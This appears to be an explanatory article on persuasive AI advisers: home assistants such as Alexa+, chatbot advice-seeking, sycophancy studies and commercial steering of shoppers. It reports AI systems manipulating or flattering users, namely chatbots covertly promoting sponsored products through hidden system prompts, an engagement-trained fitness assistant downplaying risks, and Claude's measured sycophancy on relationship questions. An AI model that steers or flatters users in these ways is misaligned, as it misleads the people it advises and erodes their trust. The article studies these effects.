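# Persuasive AI advisers: systems that give advice and recommendations, and their spread in everyday life

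## What is a persuasive AI adviser?

An AI adviser is an AI system that tells a person what to think, choose or do, whether or not it was built to give advice. A shopping assistant on a retailer's website is one, and so is a general chatbot such as ChatGPT when someone asks it about a rash or a pension. Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication, so an adviser is persuasive to the extent that its advice changes people's beliefs, preferences or plans. This applies to both good and bad advice, such as talking a smoker into quitting or a pensioner into a bad loan.

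### One question, four answers

Suppose someone asks a search engine what to have for dinner. It returns a ranked list of restaurants and recipes. The order matters because people click near the top, and some restaurants may have paid to be there. But the person still has to open the pages, compare them and decide.

A food delivery app uses a recommender system, which is software that predicts from past behaviour what a customer is likely to pick and shows that first. This is a recommendation because it singles out an option, usually without explanation. In *Artificial Influence*, an early analysis of AI-driven persuasion, Burtell and Woodside (2023) point out that companies often tune such systems for one metric, such as sales or time spent in the app, and that the metric has not always matched the user's interests.

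A neutral chatbot might ask what is in the fridge and then suggest lentil soup, because it takes half an hour and uses up the carrots. This is advice, meaning a view on what the person should do, normally given with reasons. The chatbot runs on a large language model, which first learns to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of learning whether "door" or "chair" is more likely to follow "Someone opened the". Post-training then shapes how the model behaves in conversation, often by rewarding the kinds of reply that human raters preferred. Developers increasingly look to post-training for improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

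The fourth system is the same chatbot with an added instruction to steer people towards a particular trattoria. The operator, meaning the company or person that deploys the model, has put this instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the user usually does not see. The chatbot now has a persuasive goal, an outcome in the user's beliefs or behaviour that someone has instructed or trained it to bring about. If the trattoria pays for this, it is a sponsored option. In 2023, Burtell and Woodside imagined a nearly identical case, in which a user asks a virtual romantic partner about dinner and the reply names a restaurant that pays for chatbot "airtime".

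The two chatbots can produce the same sentence. A system weighing up the evening and one following orders might both write, "Try the trattoria on the corner, it's quiet and ten minutes away", and the user can't tell from the wording which system it came from.

Many advisers can now also act. Gabriel and colleagues define an agent as a system that can perceive its surroundings and act on them autonomously in pursuit of a goal. In their example, an assistant told to book a restaurant asks about cuisine and location, checks the user's calendar, searches the web, presents options and fills in the booking form. A proactive agent suggests or acts without being asked each time. At six o'clock it might suggest a restaurant, leaving the user to approve the choice rather than make it.

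### Persuasion and manipulation

Gabriel and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which appeals to a person's capacity to reason, from manipulation, which typically bypasses that capacity by misrepresenting information or exploiting biases. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes a similar distinction between persuasion, which can work through reasons a person is able to evaluate, and manipulation, which often works covertly, by hiding the influencer's intentions or exploiting weaknesses.

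When a chatbot recommends a restaurant and truthfully mentions its quiet back room, the user can weigh that information. The chatbot manipulates the user if, to hurry them along, it falsely claims that only one table is left. A true reason that the chatbot mentions only because somebody paid for it is harder to classify.

Manipulation can also happen without anyone intending it. Gabriel and colleagues allow that a developer may intend it, but they also trace it to a badly specified training objective, personalisation that builds up a user's trust, and design choices meant to keep people engaged. In their example, a fitness assistant trained to maximise engagement might play down the risks of too much exercise, because a user who worries about injury closes the app.

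### Three sources of influence

A push towards the trattoria can start in three places, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest case is a goal set by the operator, who writes the desired outcome into the system prompt. Anyone with access to the prompt could find the instruction and delete it, but users and outside auditors rarely have that access.

Training can give a model tendencies that no operator asked for. If raters reward agreeable replies during post-training, the model may become sycophantic, which means that it tends to tell users what they want to hear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes research shifting from the mass broadcasting of misleading content to subtler forms of influence, including sycophancy and emotional exploitation. Models also often argue without being told to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated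 everyday conversations with five models, starting from questions posted on Reddit, and found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of human comments on the same posts. The figure for models includes replies that simply give a sensible reason for a suggestion, because the study counts logical appeals, the most common technique, as persuasion. The study involved no real users, so it could not measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind. It does show that the models habitually make a case, and deleting the system prompt would not remove that habit. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) examines whether post-training alone can make a model attempt persuasion that nobody prompted.

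An adviser can also have leans that nobody chose. A lean is a tendency to favour one of several defensible options, such as soup over salad, renting over buying, or one statistical method over another. When the evidence supports more than one answer, the model still has to respond, and its training determines which option it favours. Leans are hard to separate from sycophancy because both come from training. But sycophancy shows up on every subject, so developers can look for it and train against it, whereas a lean concerns one particular question and may exist without anyone at the company knowing.

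In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published by the AI company Anthropic in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work through a data problem with an AI agent. A coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour at each of four decisions. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the researchers deliberately planted this lean through a hidden system prompt, in which they also told the agent to stay honest and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. The trial is therefore evidence of how a lean can affect experts when an agent argues for it, but it cannot show which leans ordinary models have or how strongly they argue for them.

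Sycophancy and leanings that nobody chose both cause unintended persuasion, in which a system influences people without having been instructed to persuade them. A rule requiring companies to disclose their sponsors would not prevent either.

### Whether persuasion requires intent

Some researchers would not call unintended influence persuasion. This view goes back to B. J. Fogg, who founded the study of computers as persuasive technology at Stanford University in the 1990s and named it "captology". Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, defined persuasion as an attempt to change or reinforce what people do, feel or think, so it requires intention. Fogg wrote that a rainstorm may cause people to buy umbrellas but does not persuade them, because there is no intention behind it.

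In Fogg's view, machines have no intentions of their own, so any intention a computer has must come from people. It may come from the designers, as with a video game meant to teach children good health habits. It may come from whoever provides the device, as in Fogg's example of a mother who gives her son an electronic organiser in the hope that he will become more organised. Or it may come from the users themselves, as when a dieter buys a calorie counter. Fogg's later book, *Persuasive Technology*, repeats the rule in a section heading, "Persuasion Is Based on Intentions, Not Outcomes". *Persuasive Systems*, from the engineering society IEEE, still uses the designer's intent to distinguish persuasive systems from those that only inform or support a decision.

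The rule has the advantage of identifying someone responsible, but it leaves side effects without a name. To fill this gap, Atkinson (2006), in *Captology*, a critical review of Fogg's book, proposed "compusuasion" for changes in attitude or behaviour that the designers did not intend. The word did not catch on. Language models have since made the gap much larger, because many of their effects on people are unintended.

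Burtell and Woodside therefore drop the requirement. They define AI persuasion as any case in which an AI system changes what its users believe, and their main example is LaMDA, a language model that Google trained for conversation. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine was checking whether LaMDA used discriminatory language. After many conversations with it, he decided that the model was sentient. A supervisor dismissed the claim and put him on leave, and Lemoine took it to the public. Google did not want LaMDA to convince anyone of this, and it is hard to say whether the model "intended" anything. Yet Lemoine came away from talking to a machine with a new and consequential belief, and a definition of persuasion that excludes his case misses why it was worrying.

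Their wording has two drawbacks. Read literally, it counts an AI weather service that corrects someone's idea of tomorrow's temperature. It also covers only beliefs, although a diner can follow a suggestion without changing any significant belief. A definition that requires communication rather than intent, and covers behaviour as well as belief, works better because it excludes the rainstorm and includes LaMDA. It still counts the weather service, which is acceptable as long as nobody treats "persuasive" as an accusation.

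### What conversation adds to a ranked list

Fogg's other lasting idea was that computers can influence people in three roles. As a tool, a computer makes something easier or supplies information. A heart-rate monitor, for example, sounds an alarm when a runner leaves the target zone. As a medium, it provides an experience. Fogg's example was a museum exhibit in San Francisco where visitors made hypothetical sexual choices and saw how these would affect their chances of contracting HIV. As a social actor, it takes part in something like a relationship. A character called HB, on a CD-ROM for children, encouraged them to eat vegetables and praised them when they did. Praise from a computer works on adults too. In an early experiment of Fogg's, described in MIT Technology Review (2010), people were willing to do more work if the computer gave them flattering feedback.

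A ranked list is almost entirely a tool. A chatbot is a tool when it filters restaurants by price and a social actor when it congratulates the user on a good choice, and it can do both in one reply.

Burtell and Woodside explain what makes a persuader effective using four factors that the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues set out in 1953. The first is the communicator, meaning how trustworthy it seems, what people take its intentions and affiliations to be, and whether it can offer incentives. The second is the content of the message, especially its power to stir emotion. The third is the audience's motives and abilities, and often its wish to conform. The fourth is durability, since a person may seem persuaded but soon return to old habits.

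Conversation changes several of these at once. Unlike a list, a chatbot can reply when the user thinks the trattoria is too expensive, perhaps by mentioning the set menu. A chatbot with memory can also bring up the user's nut allergy or last month's anniversary. This is personalisation, which adapts the content of advice to what the system knows about the user.

With an AI adviser, the communicator changes most. A page of search results shows many competing sources, and people can learn to scroll past the advertisements. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) argue in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that in a chat, the model that answers the question also selects and describes the products, and users tend to take its single voice for impartial. Gabriel and colleagues expect automation bias, the habit of relying too heavily on machines, to make assistants seem neutral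 even where they are not.

The chat format alone does not appear to make advice more persuasive. Ischen (2022), in *Persuasive agents*, compared conversational agents with interactive websites in several studies and found them no more persuasive overall, although people who trusted an agent more, or saw it as more human-like, were more open to its influence. Those agents predate ChatGPT, but newer models give a similar result when they use neutral language. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book from a search list that ranked such books near the top, compared with 26.8% using a chatbot that displayed them first in neutral language and 61.2% using a chatbot instructed to promote them. The small gap between the search list and the neutral chatbot could easily be chance, and nearly all of the increase came from instructing the chatbot to promote the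 books.

### How researchers measure an adviser's effect

A randomised experiment assigns people to advisers by chance alone, so the groups are alike on average before anyone gets advice. If their choices then differ by more than chance would explain, the adviser caused the difference.

The rise from 22.4% to 61.2% is 38.8 percentage points, which is the difference between the two shares. Relative to the starting share, it is an increase of 173 per cent.

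Studies also differ in what they measure. Some record advice-following, which is whether people do what the adviser recommended, either by asking them or by observing them. Others use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first judgement towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. A diner who thinks €20 is a fair price for a meal, hears €30 from the chatbot and settles on €25 has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5.

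## How did home assistants become advisers?

Amazon began selling its first Echo speaker in 2014. It listened for the wake word "Alexa", sent whatever followed to Amazon's computers, and answered or carried out the command. People asked for the weather, music and alarms, and those were still the main uses ten years later, according to the research reviewed in *Hey Genie, You Got Me Thinking about My Menu Choices!* (Dubiel, Leiva and colleagues, 2024).

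A home assistant becomes an adviser when people ask it open questions, such as what to serve with pasta, or when it makes suggestions unprompted. Someone who asks it for a ten-minute timer isn't seeking advice, because they have already decided how long to boil the pasta. Alexa began making unprompted suggestions several years before it could handle open questions well.

### Suggestions nobody asked for

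In 2018 Amazon introduced Hunches, a feature that compares the state of a home's connected devices with the household's usual pattern. If someone says good night while the porch light is still on, and it is normally off by then, Alexa points this out and offers to turn it off. From 2021 users could let Alexa act on hunches without asking. The user first gives orders, then approves individual suggestions, and finally approves a whole class of actions once, in a settings menu. Shopping, where more is at stake than with a porch light, is now moving through the same stages.

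In March 2022 Rohit Prasad, then Amazon's head scientist for Alexa, told Fortune that Alexa could become "a true assistant advisor and companion". He wanted it to anticipate needs, build a morning routine from what a person did after their alarm went off, and hold conversations of up to 20 minutes. He also wanted it to suggest what to read next or what to do on a Saturday afternoon. Alexa could already do some of this. For example, if users said they were vegetarian, it took that into account when suggesting recipes and restaurants.

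The older technology held the plan back. *Exploring Anthropomorphism in Conversational Agents for Environmental Sustainability* (Giudici, Scherini and colleagues, 2025) describes rule-based chatbots, which scan what the user says and reply according to rules that developers wrote beforehand. Alexa used machine learning to recognise speech and work out the request, but developers had prepared most of its replies and actions in advance. Such an assistant can offer a lentil recipe if somebody has built a recipe function, but it can't do much if the user objects that the children hate lentils. By 2022 Alexa had more than 130,000 add-on functions, which Amazon calls skills, but Prasad still compared it to a child in the early stages of learning.

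In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa rebuilt on large language models. That December, *Amazon’s new Alexa aims to detangle household chaos* (Gerut, 2025) reported that Amazon was releasing it to anyone with an Echo device.

### What the assistants do today

Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, gave Gerut's audience an example from home. His family of six was arguing about where to go for dinner, and he asked Alexa+ which restaurants his youngest daughter had suggested earlier. It named a sushi place, and they went there. Alexa+ can also book a table, order a delivery or call an Uber through more than 150 partner companies. When connected to Amazon's Ring cameras, it can report how many packages and visitors arrived.

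Shopping advice works in a similar way. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026) describes the Japanese launch in October 2026, where an Amazon manager asked Alexa+ what you need for a mountain hike. The list included rainwear, so the manager asked for a recommendation and then told Alexa+ to put the second item in the shopping cart, all within three or four sentences. In the same month, Amazon began selling a speaker with a camera that can recognise a box of cereal someone holds up and help to reorder it (Amazon, 2026).

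In nearly all of these examples, a person speaks first, and the assistant then chooses what to propose and often carries it out. So far, assistants act unprompted mostly to control lights and run routines. Amazon has described more ambitious unprompted action, such as having groceries arrive before anyone asks, as a future direction.

Google took the same route, announcing Gemini for Home in August 2025 as the replacement for Google Assistant on its speakers and displays and opening early access that October. Users can hold longer conversations with it, for instance about what to cook with the food in the fridge, and can set up a household routine by describing it in ordinary words. Google has no grocery business on Amazon's scale to supply the ingredients, but like Amazon it sells advertising, which is its main source of revenue.

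It is hard to say how many homes have such an adviser. Amazon says that "hundreds of millions of customers" use the new Alexa experiences and talk to Alexa two to three times more. That figure counts customers, not homes, and may include people who have only used Alexa on a phone. One customer's speaker may also serve a whole family. Dubiel and colleagues cite a survey from April 2022 in which more than 82 million people in the United States owned a smart speaker, which gives a rough idea of the base that Amazon and Google could upgrade.

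### What is different about advice at home

A phone can show twenty cereals at once, but a speaker would need several minutes to read them out, so a spoken answer usually offers one or two. When Dubiel and colleagues built a voice assistant for ordering food, they limited it to two dishes per course to avoid overloading people. Even then, 13 of their 30 participants said that audio alone demanded more mental effort, and 24 wanted information the voice had left out, such as prices, nutritional details, delivery or a summary of the order. Spoken answers thus leave out other options and much of the information a person would use to judge the ones offered. A listener who wants to check has to ask for the options again. Smart displays ease the problem if the user is looking at the screen.

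Several people with different interests share the device, and anyone who speaks to it, including a child, can shape what it later proposes to everyone. Dubiel and colleagues cite a primary school experiment by Mehenni and colleagues in which children were more open to influence from a conversational agent than from a human. They also describe a deliberately "pushy" speaker that Fetwell and colleagues built to read out stories from across the political spectrum. It prompted discussions between members of the households that had one, so a recommendation at home may affect people who never asked for it.

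A device in the home can also learn when to speak. In a long-running trial by Wei and colleagues, summarised by Dubiel and colleagues, the best signs that a person would respond to a speaker's prompt included their mood, their activity, their distance from the speaker and who else was there. A speaker with microphones, a camera and a record of the household's morning routines has access to some of this information, which is mostly unavailable to a search page.

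Home assistants are often connected to the appliances that carry out their suggestions. Giudici and colleagues built an agent called Washy that recommends when to run the washing machine, based on a forecast of how much power the user's solar panels will produce. The user picks a slot and confirms when reminded, and the machine starts. Someone following printed advice would still have to walk to the machine and start it, which gives them a chance to change their mind.

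### One box of cereal

Suppose a parent finds that the cereal has run out and says, "We need cereal, what should I get?" Amazon has announced the functions used in every step that follows except the last.

The speaker names two products out of all those in the store. This step narrows the choice more than any other in the sequence, and the parent does not see it happen, because the answer leaves out the other cereals and why they were passed over. A parent who wants less sugar can say so, and an assistant built on a language model will probably handle the request, but the parent has to think of it while in the kitchen before school.

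"The second one," says the parent, and it goes into the cart. That was a real choice, though between two.

Some weeks later, one of the children holds the empty cereal box up to the camera. Alexa recognises it and helps reorder the same product. No alternative comes up, so the cereal picked on a hurried morning becomes the family's regular one.

The parent then sets up a recurring delivery, so the cereal keeps coming without anyone asking for it. The decision is now whether to stop the deliveries rather than which cereal to buy. Stopping is easy, since Amazon's shopping assistant can pause or change a recurring delivery on request, but nothing requires anyone to check the price again or look at other cereals.

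Panay described the last step in December 2025, saying that if a household orders groceries often enough, Alexa "can just order ahead of time for you moving forward". The system would then choose what to buy and when, and the family could only veto its choices.

Most people would gladly accept that arrangement for milk, and they would be right to, because comparing milk every week is a poor use of time. But if the first suggestion was mediocre, every later order repeats it, so a bias in one spoken suggestion can affect a year of purchases.

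### What Amazon earns from it

Amazon openly wants people to shop this way so that it can earn money from Alexa+. According to Gerut, its plan relies on "flywheels" from its retail business, meaning activities that reinforce one another, particularly in clothes, groceries and other consumer goods. When ordering is easier, people order more, and their longer purchase history makes later suggestions fit better. Subscription income seems secondary, since in Japan Alexa+ will cost 3,000 yen a month after the early-access period, but members of Prime, Amazon's paid loyalty scheme, get it at no extra charge.

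The most recent figures are for Alexa for Shopping, the assistant for Amazon's store. Constantin (2026) reported in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* that more than 400 million customers used it in the year to autumn 2026, and that interactions grew by 570% from the year before. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that American customers who use it spend 50% more per order than those who don't.

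That last number comes from Jassy's comparison of customers who chose to use the assistant with customers who did not, so it does not show that the assistant makes people spend more. Someone choosing a tent has more questions than someone buying batteries, and a tent also costs more. Measuring the assistant's own effect would take a randomised experiment. Amazon may well have run one, since large retailers routinely test new features this way.

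Jassy also expects Alexa for Shopping to be the main agent people use in Amazon's store, and argues that it already has their purchase history, address and payment details. About a month before that statement, Amazon had blocked Muse, a personal agent from Meta that works across many shops. A general agent could in principle tell a customer that a cereal is cheaper elsewhere, while Amazon's assistant is made by a company that is itself a seller. Amazon is also extending the assistant beyond the kitchen. In October 2026 it introduced new versions of Bee, a personal AI device that turns its owner's conversations into reminders and can connect to Alexa+ and to the store (Amazon, 2026).

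Because Amazon sells advertising, it also has an interest in which products its customers see or hear about. Its advertising sales were $19.64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 11% on the year before, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Brands that pay for a good position on a results page have even more reason to want to be one of two options read aloud. The bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues showed how far an instruction to promote certain products can sway shoppers.

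Amazon would profit if Alexa+ steered people towards whatever earns the company the most, and a customer who hears two product names has no good way to check whether it does. This doesn't prove that Alexa+ steers people that way. Before Alexa+ existed, Paay, Kjeldskov and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Can Digital Personal Assistants persuade people to exercise?* that a company which is also an online retailer might want its assistant to persuade people to buy more. Their study had found that even a very simple assistant could get people to exercise more.

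### The exercise experiment

Paay and colleagues furnished a room at Aalborg University in Denmark like a living room and put a home-made voice assistant called Ida in it. The 48 volunteers, most from the computer science department, each did jumping jacks, lunges and two arm exercises. Ida asked them to keep going for as long as they could but said they could stop whenever they liked.

Ida stayed silent during one exercise. During each of the others, it used one of three techniques from Fogg's work on persuasive computers. For suggestion, it urged people to continue or try harder. For virtual reward, it played a fanfare and announced "Level One", then "Level Two" and so on. For praise, it told them how well they were doing. Every participant experienced all four conditions, and the researchers rotated which exercise went with which condition so that a tiring exercise would not distort the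 comparison.

| Ida's feedback | Repetitions | Seconds of exercise | Average heart rate | Felt motivation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 111 | 95 | 2.35 |
| Suggestion | 56.6 | 119 | 109 | 3.15 |
| Praise | 57.0 | 125 | 102 | 3.75 |
| Virtual reward | 78.7 | 162 | 107 | 4.19 |

Virtual reward did best overall. People did about 69% more repetitions than in silence and kept going nearly 50% longer, and it was the only technique with a statistically significant effect on those two measures. Results varied widely, though, and with levels to collect, men did almost twice as many repetitions as women. All three techniques reliably raised the heart rate.

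Suggestion produced the highest heart rate, yet people found it the least motivating of the three. Thirty-one of the 48 grumbled about it, some telling Ida to shut up, while 16 visibly put in more effort when it asked. Praise felt more motivating but raised the heart rate least. Paay and colleagues note that people who could set their own coach's manner would probably choose the one they enjoy over the one that works. A company optimising for effort would choose differently, and a company optimising for sales might too.

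Ida's comments followed a fixed timetable, starting after eight seconds, regardless of what the participants were doing. The participants wore fitness trackers and generally believed that Ida was responding to them. The experiment therefore measured the effect of well-timed noises and stock phrases during a session of about 35 minutes, on people who had already agreed to exercise. It did not test whether Ida could persuade people to start exercising.

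### The food-ordering experiment

Dubiel and colleagues studied a case closer to shopping, in which the assistant questions a choice the user has just made. Thirty people at the University of Luxembourg each ordered three three-course meals by voice from an assistant called "Food Genie". They believed they were talking to a prototype, but a researcher was choosing which recorded lines to play, a method known as a Wizard of Oz study.

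In the first order, Food Genie accepted the person's choices without comment. In one of the other two, it interrupted to say that a dish was high in cholesterol and asked whether the person wanted to reconsider. In the other, it waited until the end and offered feedback, which it gave only if the person agreed. Everyone agreed and was told that a dish was high in salt.

Both kinds of feedback led people to listen to the menu again and reconsider more often than no feedback did. The researchers had expected asking permission to work better, but found no reliable difference between the two. People also took about two thirds of a second longer to answer after the interruption than when ordering without feedback. They rated Food Genie as more persuasive but less confident when it gave feedback.

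Participants did not like the interruption, though, and rated it one point less appropriate than silence on an 11-point scale. In later interviews, eleven people preferred the assistant to ask before giving feedback, nine saw no difference, and nobody preferred the interruption. One participant felt guilty about ignoring the advice because the voice sounded so much like a real person.

It is less clear whether anyone ate differently. The paper's introduction says people changed their orders more often, but its results section says the extra interest after an interruption did not lead them to change their selections. A simpler explanation for the main finding is that Food Genie asked people to reconsider. The silent version also always came first, so some of the difference may come from people getting used to the task. An earlier experiment by the same group gives reason for caution about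 voices in general. Listeners found a synthetic voice trained on debating speech more persuasive than one trained on audiobooks, but did not follow its recommendations more often.

### How far the older results carry over

Ida understood "yes" and "no", and Food Genie had a human operator and a fixed set of lines. Neither could have answered the question "compared with what?". Because Alexa+ can answer it, the percentages from these studies are weak evidence of its effect.

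The findings about listeners should hold up better. A language model can't read out a menu any faster than a script can, and people who dislike interruptions will presumably still dislike them when the assistant speaks fluently. The difference between the coaching people enjoyed and the coaching that made them work harder also depends more on people than on Ida.

A newer assistant would most likely do better at praise. Many participants thought Ida sounded sarcastic, and experienced exercisers saw no reason to be applauded for raising their arms ten times. An assistant that read the user's heart rate and had a warmer voice could avoid both problems, and might also keep people's goodwill for longer. Giudici and colleagues describe research by Cho and colleagues in which users first treated Alexa as a friend, lost interest when it could not sustain a conversation, and came to regard it as a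 tool or part of the background. Alexa+ is much better at conversation, which may remove one past limit on Alexa's influence. However, a user who can ask for a third option, or for the case against the first, has a defence that Food Genie's customers lacked.

Experiments with the newer kind of home assistant are still small. Giudici and colleagues tested Washy, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 26 people in a laboratory in Milan. One group talked to an agent that spoke as the washing machine itself, and the other to an ordinary assistant. People reported more environmentally friendly behaviour and more confidence in managing their energy use after using the system. Those who talked to the washing machine felt more connected to it, but the researchers found no notable difference in confidence between the groups. The study had no comparison group without an assistant, and the improvements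 were self-reported. Nobody used Washy at home, so the study didn't test whether people would keep waiting for the sun to do their laundry.

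## How many people now take advice from AI, and about what?

Amazon has hundreds of millions of Alexa customers, including some who use it only to set timers. Counting the people who take advice from AI is harder than counting users, partly because people use "asking AI for advice" to mean three different measures: the share of people who have ever asked for advice, the share of conversations in which someone asks for it, and the share of decisions that change because of the answer.

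The share of people who ask AI for advice, the share of conversations that are requests for advice, and the share of decisions that AI changes can differ widely even for the same group. Suppose 100 people each have 20 conversations with a chatbot in a month, and each conversation has a 6% chance of being a request for advice. That makes about 120 requests in 2,000 conversations. The chance that a person never asks is 0.94 to the 20th power, or 29%, so about 71 of the 100 people ask at least once. Now suppose the advice changes what the person does in 30 of the 120 cases, and each person makes 50 decisions a month that need any thought, or 5,000 in total. A headline could then truthfully report that 71% of people ask AI for advice, that 6% of conversations are requests for advice, or that AI changes 0.6% of decisions.

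In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an experiment on how people rely on AI advisers, 121 participants reported how often they used chatbots for any purpose and how often they asked one for advice on personal decisions or dilemmas. Only 12% had never asked for such advice. While 43% used chatbots several times a day, just 8% asked for advice that often. All but one of the participants used chatbots, so they were much heavier users than the general public.

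None of the three measures accounts for how much a decision matters, though one conversation about whether to leave a husband may matter more than a year of questions about dinner.

### A million conversations with Claude

The most detailed count of advice-seeking conversations is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic drew a random sample of 1 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, on claude.ai in March and April 2026, then filtered for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier picked out the conversations in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives, with questions such as "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?". Requests for facts or general opinions did not count. For example, asking whether to see a doctor about one's resting heart rate would count as guidance, but asking what a normal rate is would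 not.

About 38,000 conversations qualified, or 6% of the 639,000 that remained from the original million after filtering. The filter presumably gives someone who talks to Claude all day no more weight than someone who uses it once a week, so these conversations could make up a different share of Claude's total traffic.

The researchers sorted these conversations into nine topics, according to the most prominent topic in each. Health and wellness accounted for 27%, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. The other topics were personal development, law, parenting, ethics and spirituality. Because these conversations were 6% of the total, even health and wellness made up only about 1.6% of all conversations with Claude.

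Some questions were serious, including ones about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt. Some people told Claude they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional. In 22% of cases, people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, such as from family, friends or professionals. The true share is probably higher, since nobody had to mention it. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would otherwise have asked, so the share of decisions Claude influenced remains unknown.

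### How often Claude told people what they wanted to hear

Anthropic also measured sycophancy, which training can produce. A classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In some relationship conversations, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

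More sycophantic conversations were about relationships than about any other topic, because people ask about relationships more often than about spirituality. Based on the published percentages, relationships account for about a third of all sycophantic conversations.

Anthropic attributes Claude's higher rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations partly to pushback. Users challenged Claude in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But on those averages, the extra pushback would raise the relationship rate by only about half a percentage point, and that rate is 16 points above the overall one. Anthropic's other explanation, that Claude gets only one side of the story, seems more promising, because people asking about a quarrel may well leave out important parts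 of it, while people asking about a rash have little reason to omit symptoms.

Anthropic used these findings to train two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers identified the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to build artificial conversations about relationships. For each conversation, the model in training wrote two replies, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles for the model.

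To test the result, the researchers took conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. They gave the new model part of each conversation and presented the earlier replies as its own. This is a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and both new models also improved across the other topics.

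The test used conversations that had already gone wrong, so it doesn't show that the 25% has fallen to about 12% in ordinary use. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the models. The results also depend on Claude grading Claude, although staff checked a small subset by hand.

### Why the ChatGPT figure is higher

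United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that "practical guidance" was the most common category in OpenAI's research on ChatGPT, at around 29% of interactions. That is nearly five times Anthropic's 6%, which makes ChatGPT users look much more eager for advice.

Most of the difference probably comes from the definitions. OpenAI's practical guidance category includes tutoring (10.2% of conversations) and how-to advice (8.5%), according to the breakdown of its research in *How2Everything* (2026). Anthropic's definition would leave out most how-to questions, such as how to unblock a sink, because the person asking has already decided what to do. Without tutoring and how-to advice, OpenAI's category falls to about 10% of conversations. The products also attract different people, and OpenAI's published data cover only individual accounts.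 OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* still lists practical guidance among the leading uses in 2026, alongside writing and looking for information.

Small shares are large numbers at this scale. If people send 2.5 billion messages a day, 8.5% of them is more than 200 million.

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs from outside OpenAI, and classed only 14.7% of Australian conversations as practical guidance. About 80% of that guidance was related to work. *How2Everything* found that WildChat and a similar collection contain a smaller share of how-to advice than ChatGPT itself, apparently because people reached the models through open public access points rather than the normal product. The low figure may therefore reflect who used those access points more than how Australians use ChatGPT.

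### Health, the most studied subject

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults from June 2026. Pew asked whether people ever use an AI chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and then asked those who do whether they ever use one for each of eight health-related reasons. 34% of adults said they do so for at least one reason. The most common reasons were to get health information quickly (28%) and to find out what is causing symptoms (25%).

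Only 15% of adults, or 29% of chatbot users, used a chatbot to help decide whether to see a doctor, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). This is the only reason on the list that is plainly about what to do next. Anthropic would probably class much of the rest as looking up information. In practice, looking up information and seeking advice overlap, since a person who asks what a lump might be may use the answer to decide whether to see a doctor.

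It is unclear whether chatbots mainly help people who lack other sources of care. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. Use was also higher among people under 30 (44%) than among those aged 65 and over (17%). KFF, an American health research organisation, found smaller differences by income and education, with about three in ten people in each group using AI for health information at least monthly.

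Counts of people who have ever used AI for advice include those who rarely do. When Pew asked in October 2025 how often people got health information from chatbots, 7% said often or extremely often and 59% said never, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice*. When YouGov asked Americans where they turn first for health guidance, 8% named AI tools, 24% search engines and 22% healthcare professionals.

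West Health (2026) and the polling company Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 American adults in late 2025. A quarter of them, equivalent to over 66 million people, reported using AI for health information or advice. Among those who had done so in the past 30 days, 14% said they had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider because of the information or advice they got. Gallup projects this to 14 million adults, although 14% of 66 million would be closer to 9 million. The survey relies on people's own accounts of why they skipped visits, and some of those visits may have been unnecessary.

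### Life decisions and feeling manipulated

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,505 American adults, including 1,163 users of large language models, by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. Of the users, 49% said the models had played a role in managing a medical condition, 34% in moving to a new career, 29% in making major financial decisions and 17% in choosing a new place to live. Asked separately what they use chatbots for, 43% chose major decision-making and 76% chose product research.

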